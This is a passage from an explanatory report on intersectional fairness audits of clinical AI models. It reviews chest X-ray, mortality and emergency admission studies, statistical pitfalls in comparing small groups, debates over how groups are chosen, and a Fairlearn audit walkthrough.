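Much of the evidence on how clinical models perform for intersectional groups comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections that include patients' sex, age, and sometimes race. Researchers have also audited models that predict death and hospital admission.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained one image classifier on each of three public collections and one on all three combined: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Together, the collections hold 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One output was "no finding", meaning the image shows none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis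 rate is the share of images with a recorded disease that the model labels "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, patients whose disease the model missed would go to the back of the queue.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had race and insurance data only for the MIMIC-CXR dataset. In that dataset, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. They also combined two attributes at a time, leaving out groups of 15 or fewer. The model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest groups did not consistently have the worst results.

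Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The result for people over 80 rests on only 37 relevant images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

CheXzero is a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without separate disease labels. To test for a disease, a user checks whether the image matches a sentence such as "The patient has pneumonia" better than its opposite. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam and found a similar pattern. In MIMIC-CXR, it missed disease more often in women, Black patients and people aged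 18 to 40, and more often still in Black women. Among women, the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, but the disparities also appeared in collections it had not been trained on.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but the gap in missed diagnoses between white men and Black women was larger for the model. The evidence for this larger gap is weaker than the reported p-value of about $10^{-206}$ suggests. If the 666 images matched the demographics of the full CheXpert dataset, only about 15 would show Black women, and only those with the disease in question would count toward missed diagnoses. The p-value probably comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, in which case drawing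 more resamples would make it smaller without adding any patients.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, examined four tasks: detecting COVID-19 and other chest abnormalities on X-rays, and glaucoma and macular degeneration on photographs of the eye. For each group, they measured how often the model scored the group's true cases above non-cases from the whole dataset. In all four tasks, the gap between the best and worst groups was larger among intersectional groups than among single-attribute groups, and Lin and colleagues conclude that intersections amplify bias.

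This is partly arithmetic, because the result for all women is an average of the results for younger and older women. Splitting women by age can therefore only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. Lin and colleagues had also chosen to combine the attributes with the largest gaps. They then retrained the models with a method that concentrates on the worst-ranked group. This narrowed the gap by between 25% and 54% in 15 of 17 comparisons, with little change in overall AUROC, and widened it in the other two.

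### Advance care planning at Stanford

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) audits two models that Stanford's hospital could use to choose patients for advance care planning, which means talking to seriously ill patients about the care they want. One model came from Epic, which sells electronic health record software, and the other from Stanford. Both predict whether a patient will die within about a year.

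Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the audit asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year (two years in primary care). A "no" counted as a true case. The audit covered primary care, general hospital wards and a cancer ward. The Epic model had its lowest results on the cancer ward, for Hispanic men whose race the records gave as "Other":

| Epic model, cancer ward | True cases | Flagged | Sensitivity |
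|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 105 | 28 | 27% |
| Hispanic, race "Other" | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Men in that group | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Women in that group | 9 | 2 | 22% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, or one minus the false negative rate. The model also gave the 17 men in this group low scores. Their predicted risks added up to 1.4 deaths, while clinicians expected that 13 might die. For everyone on the ward, the figures were 34.8 and 105.

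Lu and colleagues gave the men's sensitivity a confidence interval of 0 to 0, because resampling 13 missed patients always produces 13 missed patients. An exact binomial interval runs from 0 to 25%, so the men's true sensitivity could be close to the overall 27%. If it were 27%, the model would miss all 13 about 2% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence of lower sensitivity if the audit had tested one group, but it tested dozens. The evidence for a difference between the sexes is even weaker, because if the model flagged two of these 22 patients at random, both would be women about 16% of the time.

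There is also some doubt about whether the model underestimated the men's risk or the clinicians overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because clinicians on this ward identified similar shares of true cases across racial groups. On the general wards, though, clinicians named 68% of Asian patients as true cases and 18% of Hispanic patients with race "Other". In earlier studies, the surprise question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die.

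The Stanford model did not have the same problem on the cancer ward, where it found 89% of true cases. However, it flagged 75% of the patients there, and the clinicians whose answers determined which cases were true could see its flags.

### Emergency admissions at two Boston hospitals

Audits usually stop after measuring the gaps. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) asked whether correcting a model for each attribute separately also fixes it for intersectional groups, or whether developers must correct for the intersections directly.

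The models predict whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed, so that staff can start looking for one early. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019 and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019. The admission rate was 29.5% at Beth Israel and 16.3% at Boston Children's. The models' inputs included the patient's main complaint, vital signs, previous admissions, race, ethnicity and gender.

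Lett and colleagues tried two corrections. One is multicalibration, which they applied to the finished model's scores. The other, fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation, acts during training and lowers the false negative rate of the worst-served group while keeping the model accurate overall. They applied each correction to single-attribute groups and, separately, to combinations, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data into equal training and test halves. The results are averages across the intersectional groups:

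| | No correction | Single attributes | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, Beth Israel | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At Boston Children's, the intersectional correction lowered the false negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected model's in every case. The only visible drawback was at Boston Children's, where the correction for false negatives lowered precision at very high thresholds.

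Correcting for single attributes achieved about half of the possible improvement at Beth Israel and most of the improvement in calibration at Boston Children's. Moving from single attributes to intersections reduced calibration error by less than one percentage point at both hospitals. At Beth Israel, the model also identified about seven more patients per thousand who needed admission. These gains are modest, but achieving them barely reduced overall performance. Some groups gained more, with calibration error falling from 0.091 to 0.062 for Asian men and from 0.102 to 0.089 for Black women.

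Lett and colleagues considered only groups that made up at least 0.1% of visits, to avoid fitting chance patterns in tiny groups. That is about 160 visits at Beth Israel but only 22 at Boston Children's. Among American Indian and Alaska Native boys who were not Hispanic, the intersectional correction lowered the false negative rate from 13.4% to 10.3%, with a reported p-value of 0.02. But Boston Children's had recorded only 11 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients of either sex, and each of the 100 splits put some of those in the training half. The interval for the improved rate runs from 0 to 29%. The p-value was calculated as if the splits were independent, but they all reuse the same visits, so it overstates how much is known about these children.

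### Groups that the records do not name

Audits can only compare groups that the records describe. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, let an algorithm form the groups instead. Using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, they trained a model to detect an enlarged heart. A second, general-purpose image model converted each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A clustering algorithm then grouped images that looked alike and had received similar predictions. The researchers formed the groups on one set of images and measured the detection model's performance on another.

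Performance varied more across the 15 discovered groups than across 17 conventional groups defined by a single characteristic, such as sex, race, weight or the angle of the X-ray. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups and from 80% to 94% across the conventional ones. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups and from 39% to 60% across the conventional ones. After correcting for multiple tests, Bissoto and colleagues still found significant differences in accuracy for 11 of the 15 discovered groups.

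Part of this difference arises because the method uses the model's predictions to form groups. In the worst group, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly clears) was 2%. Its accuracy was 61%, the same as the share of patients who had the condition. The group is still worth knowing about because about four in ten of its positive predictions are wrong, but it is defined by the model's confident predictions rather than by a type of patient. Bissoto and colleagues also did not compare the discovered groups with combinations of recorded characteristics, so the experiment does not show that the method outperforms an ordinary intersectional audit.

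The researchers checked whether the groups were meaningful by looking for recorded characteristics that were unusually common in each one. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices explained the groups best, while race explained little. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Several groups matched no recorded characteristic. In a separate test, the researchers added two artificial marks to the images, and the method correctly separated images with neither mark, one mark or both.

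Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 X-rays with pacemaker annotations, though 200 images are too few to be sure of a three-point gain. Using a second image model trained on medical data produced gaps of similar size but different groups, so the groups depend on the tool as well as on the patients.

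### Measures that change with the group

A gap between two groups is evidence about the model only if the measure would be equal for groups that the model handles equally well. Accuracy and precision (the share of flagged patients who truly have the condition) do not meet this requirement. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases and clears 90% of non-cases in both of two groups:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
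|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 85% |
| Precision | 47% | 89% |

A model can make each kind of error equally often in two groups, yet its positive predictions can be nearly twice as reliable in one of them if the condition is more common there. In *meval*, which introduces a statistical toolbox, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found a related example in a skin-lesion classifier. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, but the differences mostly followed the groups' base rates, and none of the differences in AUROC was significant. Base rates also affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which medical studies often report for rare conditions.

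The usual measure of calibration error depends on the size of the group. The expected calibration error sorts the $n$ people in a group into bands by predicted risk and averages the distance between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of people in band $b$, $\bar y_b$ the share of them who have the outcome, and $\bar p_b$ their average predicted risk. Chance moves $\bar y_b$ away from $\bar p_b$ even when every prediction is right, and because the formula takes absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. With ten bands and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of about 0.10 in a group of 100 people and 0.01 in a group of 10,000.

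In the emergency admissions study, American Indian and Alaska Native men made up 0.1% of visits at Beth Israel, so each test half contained roughly 80 of them. The intersectional correction reduced their calibration error from 0.119 to 0.097. These two errors can reasonably be compared because the group's size did not change. But chance alone could produce an error of about this size in such a small group, so the figures do not show that the model is worse calibrated for these men than for white women, who made up 31% of visits. Sutariya and Petersen recommend a version of the measure that corrects for this bias in small groups.

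### Different points on the same curve

False negative and false positive rates depend on where a group's scores lie relative to the threshold, not directly on the base rate. Suppose an X-ray model gives each image a "no finding" score and classifies patients who score above 1.5 as healthy. In group A, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ill patients and 2 for healthy ones. In group B, every score is half a point higher.

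| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ill patients whom the model declares healthy | 7% | 16% |
| Healthy patients whom the model does not clear | 31% | 16% |

The two groups have identical ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, so the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both. The single threshold puts the groups at different points on that curve, and the model misses more than twice as many ill patients in group B.

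Sutariya and Petersen found this pattern when they repeated the MIMIC-CXR analysis with a new model. They kept one frontal image per patient and built a test set of 1,757 images with similar numbers from each of five racial groups. The specificity for "no finding", which is one minus the underdiagnosis rate, again differed significantly by race, but the AUROC did not. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the common threshold fell at different points on them.

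A shift in scores like group B's also fits the original results, in which the groups with the most missed disease had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that the model was selectively underdiagnosing those groups. The direction of the shift can differ between diseases. In the enlarged-heart model that Bissoto and colleagues tested, sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for all patients (60% against 47%) and specificity was lower (89% against 94%), while the AUROC was 0.86 for both.

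The re-analysis does not prove that the AUROCs are equal, because the test set had only about 35 "no finding" images per racial group. If a group's AUROC is around 0.8, its margin of error is about 9 points. The specificity estimates used roughly nine times as many images, so a gap in specificity was easier to detect.

Equal AUROCs do not help the ill patients in group B who are sent home because the model classifies them as healthy. They do show that the remedy is to adjust the scores or the threshold, and that the developer need not look for better images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems with the obvious fix, a separate threshold for each group. The hospital would have to know each patient's group, racial categories have unclear boundaries, the right threshold for a small group is hard to estimate, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds.

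An audit can also use a measure that applies the same threshold to every group. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a subgroup AUROC, which calculates sensitivity over the whole population and the false positive rate within one group. A group whose healthy members receive unusually high disease scores gets a lower value, whereas the ordinary AUROC might not change. Meissen and colleagues also gave every test group a base rate of 50%. Their models learned what healthy X-rays look like and flagged anything unusual. Even with equal numbers of men and women in the training data, the models did better on men in all three datasets tested.

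### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these measures compare a model's predictions with a record of what was true. If doctors have missed more disease in some groups, the record contains those mistakes. Suppose 100 Black patients have a lung disease and their doctors diagnosed 70 of them. A model that reproduces the record perfectly has a measured false negative rate of 0%, although it misses 30 patients. A better model that finds all 100 appears to raise 30 false alarms.

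Every audit above that used hospital records shows signs of this problem. Software extracted most of the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether the software works equally well for all patients, and that doctors underdiagnose some diseases in Black patients. Their model may therefore have missed more disease than the audit measured.

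The emergency models predict admission, which depends on a doctor's decision as well as on how ill the patient is. At Beth Israel, 14% of visits by Black patients ended in admission, compared with 39% of visits by white patients. Differences in age and in the reasons for visiting may account for much of this gap. But if doctors were also less likely to admit Black patients who were just as ill, a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce that bias, and correcting the model for every intersection would not help. Lu and colleagues cite an algorithm that used health spending to measure need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less.

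An auditor can sometimes find a better outcome measure, such as deaths or a repeat reading by several specialists. These measures are expensive and usually cover few patients, which makes small intersectional groups even smaller.

### What equal and unequal results can show

Even with correct labels and unlimited data, the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%. In group A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk. In group B, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. A model that predicts every risk exactly and flags patients above 50% is right for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, which is the highest accuracy possible with the same information. It misses 10% of the cases in group A and 40% in group B.

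Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which results to expect from such an ideal model when groups differ. Groups may differ in their characteristics, such as age, or in the outcomes of people with the same recorded characteristics. Illness may also be more common in one group, or look different there. Ideal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases. An ideal model that takes group membership into account is always calibrated within each group, but its error rates generally differ between groups.

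A model can therefore perform equally well across groups and still be worse than it could be for some of them. Unequal results may reflect a poorly fitted model, or a group whose outcomes are harder to predict from the available data. The gap can be harmful in either case. If patients in group B have had less access to care and their records contain fewer test results, the missing information is part of their disadvantage.

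To separate these explanations, Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled comparison:

1. Choose something that might explain the gap, such as patients' recorded characteristics.
2. Reweight the whole population so that its distribution of those characteristics matches the group's.
3. Compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group.

If the gap disappears, the group's different mix of characteristics explains it. On American census data, recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in a model that predicts income than in one that predicts public health insurance coverage. Adding race as an input to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

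The comparison cannot show that a model is good. If a model does badly on older patients because the developer had few of them in the training data, and one group is older, matching on age removes the gap, but the developer is still responsible for the poor performance. The comparison also fails when the matched characteristics nearly identify the group, because reweighting the population then mostly selects the group itself. This is a serious limitation for X-rays. In a sample of 480 images, Yang and colleagues could identify Black women from CheXzero's internal representation with an AUROC of 0.83.

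The people in the data may also not represent the people the model will serve. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients who went into intensive care, so about 100,000 of its images have none. Audits by race therefore cover sicker patients than those in the emergency department, where a hospital might use a screening model. Pfohl and colleagues show that if both the outcome and the group affect who enters the data, even a model that is ideal for each group in the data may be miscalibrated elsewhere.

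### What the audits have not tested

Most of these audits combine only two attributes, chosen from sex, age, race and insurance type. Lu and colleagues at Stanford and Lett and colleagues at Boston Children's combine three, but only by counting race and ethnicity separately. None of the audits reports on intersectional groups that include disability or language. They also draw on few hospitals. MIMIC-CXR and the larger emergency dataset come from Beth Israel Deaconess, and CheXpert and the advance care planning audit come from Stanford.

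Few models have been tested at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. One exception is the classifier in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025). It was trained first on more than 565,000 artificial X-rays with a planned mix of ages, sexes and races, and then on real ones from MIMIC-CXR. On more than 137,000 images from five institutions, it had a 19.3% smaller underdiagnosis gap than a model trained without the artificial images. Yang and colleagues found less consistent results for CheXzero, which had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the other four collections. Their collections from outside the United States did not record race, so they could not check the result for Black women there.

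The largest omission in these studies is that none followed patients whose care a model had influenced. All of them tested models on stored records. An X-ray finding that a model misses matters less if a radiologist reads every image the same day than if the model decides who waits. In the Stanford audit, all ten clinicians and programme leaders who saw the results said that performance in subgroups would affect their decision to use a model. It is still unknown whether such decisions reduce missed diagnoses in any group.

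## Choosing the groups, and what group comparisons leave out

Clinical audits cover only a few attributes, largely because those are the ones hospitals record. Whoever collected the data has usually chosen the categories too, and different categories can change the result.

### What a broad label hides

American hospitals often record only a broad race group, so an Indian patient and a Chinese patient both appear as "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tested five risk scores on 418,000 emergency department visits using 26 narrower groups, and found significant performance differences within the broad ones. These differences were often larger than those between broad groups, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Narrower groups are smaller, so chance alone would widen the differences somewhat.

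MAIHDA removes much of that chance variation, and a study that used it on physics students also found large differences. In *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, Le, Angell and colleagues (2025) estimated test scores for 19 Asian subgroups among 16,810 students at American universities. The subgroups' average scores at the end of the course spanned 15.4 percentage points. The lowest-scoring subgroup finished about where the highest-scoring one started. A single "Asian" estimate differed from the subgroups' estimates by an average of 4 points, which Le and colleagues equate to four or five weeks of a 16-week course. These are exam results, not model errors, but a model that receives only the label "Asian" cannot learn such differences from it.

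A label's name can also fail to show whom it covers. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) points out that 97% of people who gave their race as "Other" in the 2000 US census also said they were Hispanic. Researchers also disagree on categories. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites a review of 60 fairness papers that used 14 different schemes for race, none of which matched the US census.

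### Reference groups

A gap also depends on which group the auditor compares the others with. The model in the earlier example has error rates of 10% for white men, 20% for white women, 30% for Black men and 50% for Black women. The table gives each group's gap in percentage points.

| Compared with | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | +10 | +20 | +40 |
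| Black men | −20 | −10 | 0 | +20 |
| The average, if the groups are equally large | −17.5 | −7.5 | +2.5 | +22.5 |
| The average, if 70% are white men and 10% are in each other group | −7 | +3 | +13 | +33 |

White women do better than average in the third row and worse than average in the fourth, although the model treats them the same way in both. The average mostly reflects the largest group, so the mix of groups in the data can change whether a group appears above or below average.

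Many auditors use white men as the reference group. Wang and colleagues object that this can reinforce the idea that the privileged group is the norm, and they recommend choosing each comparison for a reason. For example, social scientists have compared working-class women with working-class men, and Latina domestic workers with an earlier generation of African American domestic workers.

Comparing only the best- and worst-served groups avoids choosing a reference group but ignores everyone in between. If a model finds 10%, 20% and 80% of the true cases in three groups, the largest gap is 70 points, and it is still 70 points if the middle group's figure rises to 60%. Groups can also stay in much the same order even when the gap is small. Wang and colleagues trained models on census data to predict income for four groups defined by race and sex. One fairness method cut the largest gap in true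 positive rates from 13.9 points to 2.8. Over repeated runs, the group with the lowest base rate still ranked third of four on average, and the group with the highest base rate ranked between first and second. If many lenders' models each put the same group slightly behind, the same people are disadvantaged repeatedly, so Wang and colleagues suggest reporting the ranks as well as the gap.

### Attributes that are missing or inferred

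Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 67% compared groups by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity, 36% by age and 7% by income. None used disability, and the review does not list gender identity among the attributes. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it will have missed many audits, but probably not a large body of work on disability.

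Sometimes a system has no category for a group. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) recounts what happens when Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, goes through airport security. The operator of the body scanner has to press "male" or "female", and the machine flags Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. If the data record every passenger as male or female, an auditor cannot calculate a separate false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers.

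When an attribute is missing, auditors can estimate it, for instance from census data on where someone lives. Mistakes in these estimates matter most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of patients, and a method identifies all its members but wrongly adds 1% of everyone else. About half of the people it assigns to the group do not belong there. If the model's true error rate is 50% for the group and 10% for others, the auditor will measure an error rate of about 30% for the group. This calculation assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but they often will be related. For example, a Black patient whom the method labels white may live in a mostly white area and receive different care. The measured gap can then be too large or too small. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes ways to improve disparity estimates based on such noisy labels.

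Asking people directly is more accurate, but it costs money and creates records that could harm them if leaked. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest asking patients and staff which few extra attributes matter most for a given tool, and collecting only those. They also suggest federated learning, in which hospitals keep their records and share only computed results, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that it is hard to tell whether a given person is in the data.

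Neither technique works well for the smallest groups. Noise with a standard deviation of three people hardly affects a count of 300 errors among 600 patients, but it makes a count of three errors among six unreliable. Without noise, publishing any false negative rate for a group of one reveals that person's diagnosis, because the rate covers only people who have the disease. An auditor who follows the advice to list every group with its size and result therefore has to withhold some figures or make them less precise.

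### Kong's dilemma

Kong argues that no choice of groups can rescue the usual definition of intersectional fairness. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under the usual definition, a model is fair if some statistic, such as the selection rate, is roughly equal across all groups formed by combining the protected attributes. Someone therefore has to decide which attributes count.
2. The list of attributes that could matter has no natural end. Kong imagines a hiring model that has learned from 25 years of applications to prefer Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast to Asian men with American citizenship and degrees from the West Coast. The difference may be a coincidence, or it may call for protection.
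3. If the definition covers every attribute, the groups keep splitting until each contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a billion groups. Equal treatment of individuals also says nothing in particular about bias against women of colour, which was the reason for the definition.
4. If it covers only some attributes, someone has to stop the splitting. Researchers usually stop at groups large enough to measure, which leaves out people who are rare in the data because of the discrimination they face.
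5. Any stopping point is open to the charge that it is arbitrary, and a model can then be fair to the chosen groups and unfair to others. That is fairness gerrymandering again.

The first three steps are sound. The fifth is weaker, because a choice that people can dispute is not necessarily arbitrary. For example, an auditor may check race and sex because an employer has a record of discriminating on those grounds, which is a reason others can argue with. Still, because some unchecked combination could always fare badly, the dilemma means that nobody can justifiably call a model intersectionally fair without naming the groups.

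### Places to stop

The attributes that the law protects are the simplest choice, but they are only a minimum, and a lack of legal protection is a poor reason to leave out other attributes. Kong argues that the law lags behind. Protection against discrimination by sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, and an auditor who had relied on the law before then would have ignored both.

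Knowledge of the setting can extend that list. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three predictive tools that Stanford's hospital system was considering, and identified 11 groups at risk. These included dialysis patients, whose laboratory results fluctuate; young Black athletes, whose normal heart tracings can look like disease; and people with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions. None of the 73 published studies had compared patients by their English proficiency. Most of the 11 are untested suspicions, and they depend on who was interviewed. For example, the clinician who raised dialysis could think of no racial inequity in the same tool.

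Wang and colleagues propose evaluating a model on the finest categories in the data, regardless of the categories used to train it. They trained models with Asian people and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, and as more than ten, and each time measured the gaps among the more than ten groups. Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest gaps. On data about travel time to work, training with two groups worked best. Developers therefore have to test which labels help in training. For evaluation, Wang and colleagues advise adding error bars to small groups' results and reporting the larger group's results alongside them.

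This rule makes it harder for an auditor to pick convenient groups, but whoever designed the form has already made choices. Sample size also limits which groups can be compared. Wang and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 300 people before they began. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) audited a COVID-19 risk model using records with 8 different answers about race and 48 about ethnicity, but the sample was too small even to divide each race into Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

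A computer search for badly served groups removes the need to name them in advance. It might well find the citizens with West Coast degrees in Kong's example, but it would not show whether they deserve protection, and it could not find nonbinary passengers in data that records only two sexes. The three replies work best together, with the law as a minimum, local knowledge to add attributes, and a search to catch combinations that nobody suspected.

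### Groups and power

Kong's broader objection is that intersectionality was always mainly about how racism and sexism shape institutions, not about dividing people into cells. On this view, Black women are worse off because of those institutions, and the categories only show who is affected. Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence gives an example of a problem that sorting women into finer groups would not have solved. Services designed around white middle-class women failed many women of colour, who could not leave a violent partner because of poverty, child care responsibilities, biased employers or a lack of translated information.

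Kong also argues that equal rates are not always fair. Suppose a philosophy department has 30 white male applicants and 3 Black women, and its model admits a third of each group. The model satisfies the definition by admitting ten white men and one Black woman. Yet by one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned an American doctorate in philosophy. Kong thinks the model may need to favour the Black women. This is a moral claim about making up for past exclusion. Many people reject it, and no audit could settle it.

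In *Translating Intersectionality to Fair Machine Learning in Health Sciences*, Lett and La Cava (2023) argue that the aim should be more equal health rather than better model metrics. They draw on six concepts from a textbook by the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge: social inequality, power, relationality (how categories and forms of disadvantage depend on one another), social context, complexity and social justice. In a summary, La Cava's laboratory (2023) applies the concepts to data collection, to moving a model from one hospital to another, and to studies of its effects after deployment. It also concludes that some uses may be unsuitable for machine learning if the data cannot represent marginalised groups. An auditor whose data include six Hispanic women over 80 could therefore advise against using the model, an option that statistical methods do not offer.

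Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, turned this view into advice for developers. They found 268 papers at two AI ethics conferences that mentioned intersectionality, judged that 63 used it in the broader sense, and grouped 206 recommendations from those into five themes. Developers should:

- work with other disciplines before defining the problem in technical terms;
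- write down their own position in society and whose views are missing;
- pay affected communities and give them a share in decisions;
- analyse who gains from the system and who can contest it;
- ask whether to build it at all before choosing data and metrics.

The fourth theme matters in cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly pursued 26,000 families, many with dual nationality, for fraud. Even if the false accusations had been spread evenly across groups, the accused families would have had the same trouble clearing their names.

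The advice is plausible but largely untested. Vethman and colleagues discussed it with 27 volunteers from a Dutch research institute, not with people harmed by AI systems. Some volunteers said that funding can make an AI solution a goal in itself, which leaves developers little room to ask whether to build one.

Measurement remains necessary because harms are easy to deny without it, and the critics rely on it too. Kong begins with the error rates from Gender Shades, and supports the argument about mortgages with 2017 rejection rates of 18.4% for Black applicants and 8.8% for white applicants. Vethman and colleagues accept that such figures can signal an injustice, but warn against using them to certify that a system is free of bias. *Differential Fairness*, a later paper on the ratio-based definition, argues for combining technical work with the humanities and social science. A gap between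 groups can show that something is wrong, but deciding what caused it and what to change takes other kinds of evidence.

### How health researchers use the term

Reviews suggest that most work on AI in health uses little of this theory. In *Frameworks encompassing intersectional perspective of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amaya-Santos, Vargas and Bermúdez-Tamayo (2026) examined 43 publications from 2014 to 2024 that offered frameworks for health AI. About half addressed sex or gender and 44% race or ethnicity, but only 14% addressed disability and 9% citizenship. They rated nearly half of the publications as highly inclusive but found uneven attention to intersectionality.

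*Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, a November 2026 review, found that 7 of 22 publications considered two or more kinds of disadvantage together. Most of these combined age with something else, such as limited digital skills among older people. The other 15 looked at one category at a time or only described their participants.

Neither review covers what developers of health models do when they say they are applying intersectionality. Dinh, St Louis and colleagues published a plan for such a review, *Intersectionality in AI and Machine Learning for Health Care*, in September 2026. Their January search returned 4,191 records, including duplicates and papers that screening will exclude. They intended to submit the results by the end of October, but no results paper appears to have come out by early December.

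The review by Dinh and colleagues will record whether each study uses intersectionality only as a framing idea, as a method, or as a way of involving patients. It may miss much of the technical work because computer scientists publish many of their fairness methods at conferences. Dinh and colleagues searched medical, nursing and psychology databases and removed conference material from two of them.

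## Software libraries for intersectional audits

Once the groups are chosen, free Python libraries can do most of the calculations. The main ones are Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360, Aequitas, meval and FairLogue. All five measure a model's errors for each group, but they differ in whether they combine attributes automatically and in how much they help with small groups.

### One audit in Fairlearn

Fairlearn grew out of a project at Microsoft Research. Its main tool, MetricFrame, calculates any measure the auditor chooses, group by group, from the true outcomes, the model's decisions and one or more columns of protected attributes. The mental health tutorial by Wang and colleagues shows how an audit works.

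An imaginary hospital trains a model to sort psychiatric patients into those with schizophrenia and those with an affective disorder such as depression. The simulated records copy a pattern for which there is evidence in real ones, in which clinicians misdiagnose Black men in particular with schizophrenia. The model is right for 93.8% of 1,000 test patients. An auditor would then:

1. Prepare a table with one row per patient, giving the recorded diagnosis, the model's diagnosis, race and sex. Fairlearn does not need access to the model itself.
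2. Choose the measure. Wang and colleagues use the false positive rate, here the share of patients with an affective disorder whom the model labels as having schizophrenia. That mistake brings stigma and treatment with worse side effects.
3. Pass race and sex to MetricFrame together. Four races and two sexes give eight groups, and a combination with no members appears as a missing value.
4. Decide on a minimum size. In Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, the developers strongly recommend adding a count of each group's members. A false positive rate uses only the patients without schizophrenia, so the auditor should count those too, for example by asking for each group's confusion matrix.
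5. Request confidence intervals by setting a number of bootstrap resamples and the quantiles to report. The example in Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* uses the quantiles 0.159 and 0.841, which give a 68% interval. A 95% interval needs 0.025 and 0.975, and many more than the example's 100 resamples, since only two or three of those would lie beyond each end.
6. Read each group's rate alongside its count and interval.

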